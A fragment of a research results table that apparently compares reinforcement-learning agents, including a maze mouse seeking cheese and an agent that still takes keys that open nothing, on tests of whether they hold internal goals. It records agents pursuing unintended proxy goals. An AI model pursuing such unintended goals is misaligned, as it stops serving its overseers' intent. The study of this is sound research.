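| **Selectivity** | Partly passed, but the edit mostly acts like hiding the cheese | Edits redirect the agent, but none is specific to one object | Transplants add a pursuit; effect on others not measured | Edits change the route, not the goal |
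| **Combination** | One combination works: cheese-seeking down, corner-seeking up | Not tried | Mostly passed | Not tried; only one known goal |
| **History** | Partly passed, across 15 networks | Blue-first habit fits, but no comparison network | Not tried | Not tried |
| **Outcome: route blocked** | Longer routes make the mouse less likely to seek cheese; blocking not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Passed in five hand-made levels |
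| **Outcome: result spoiled** | Not tried | Agent still takes keys that open nothing; spoiling the keys themselves not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
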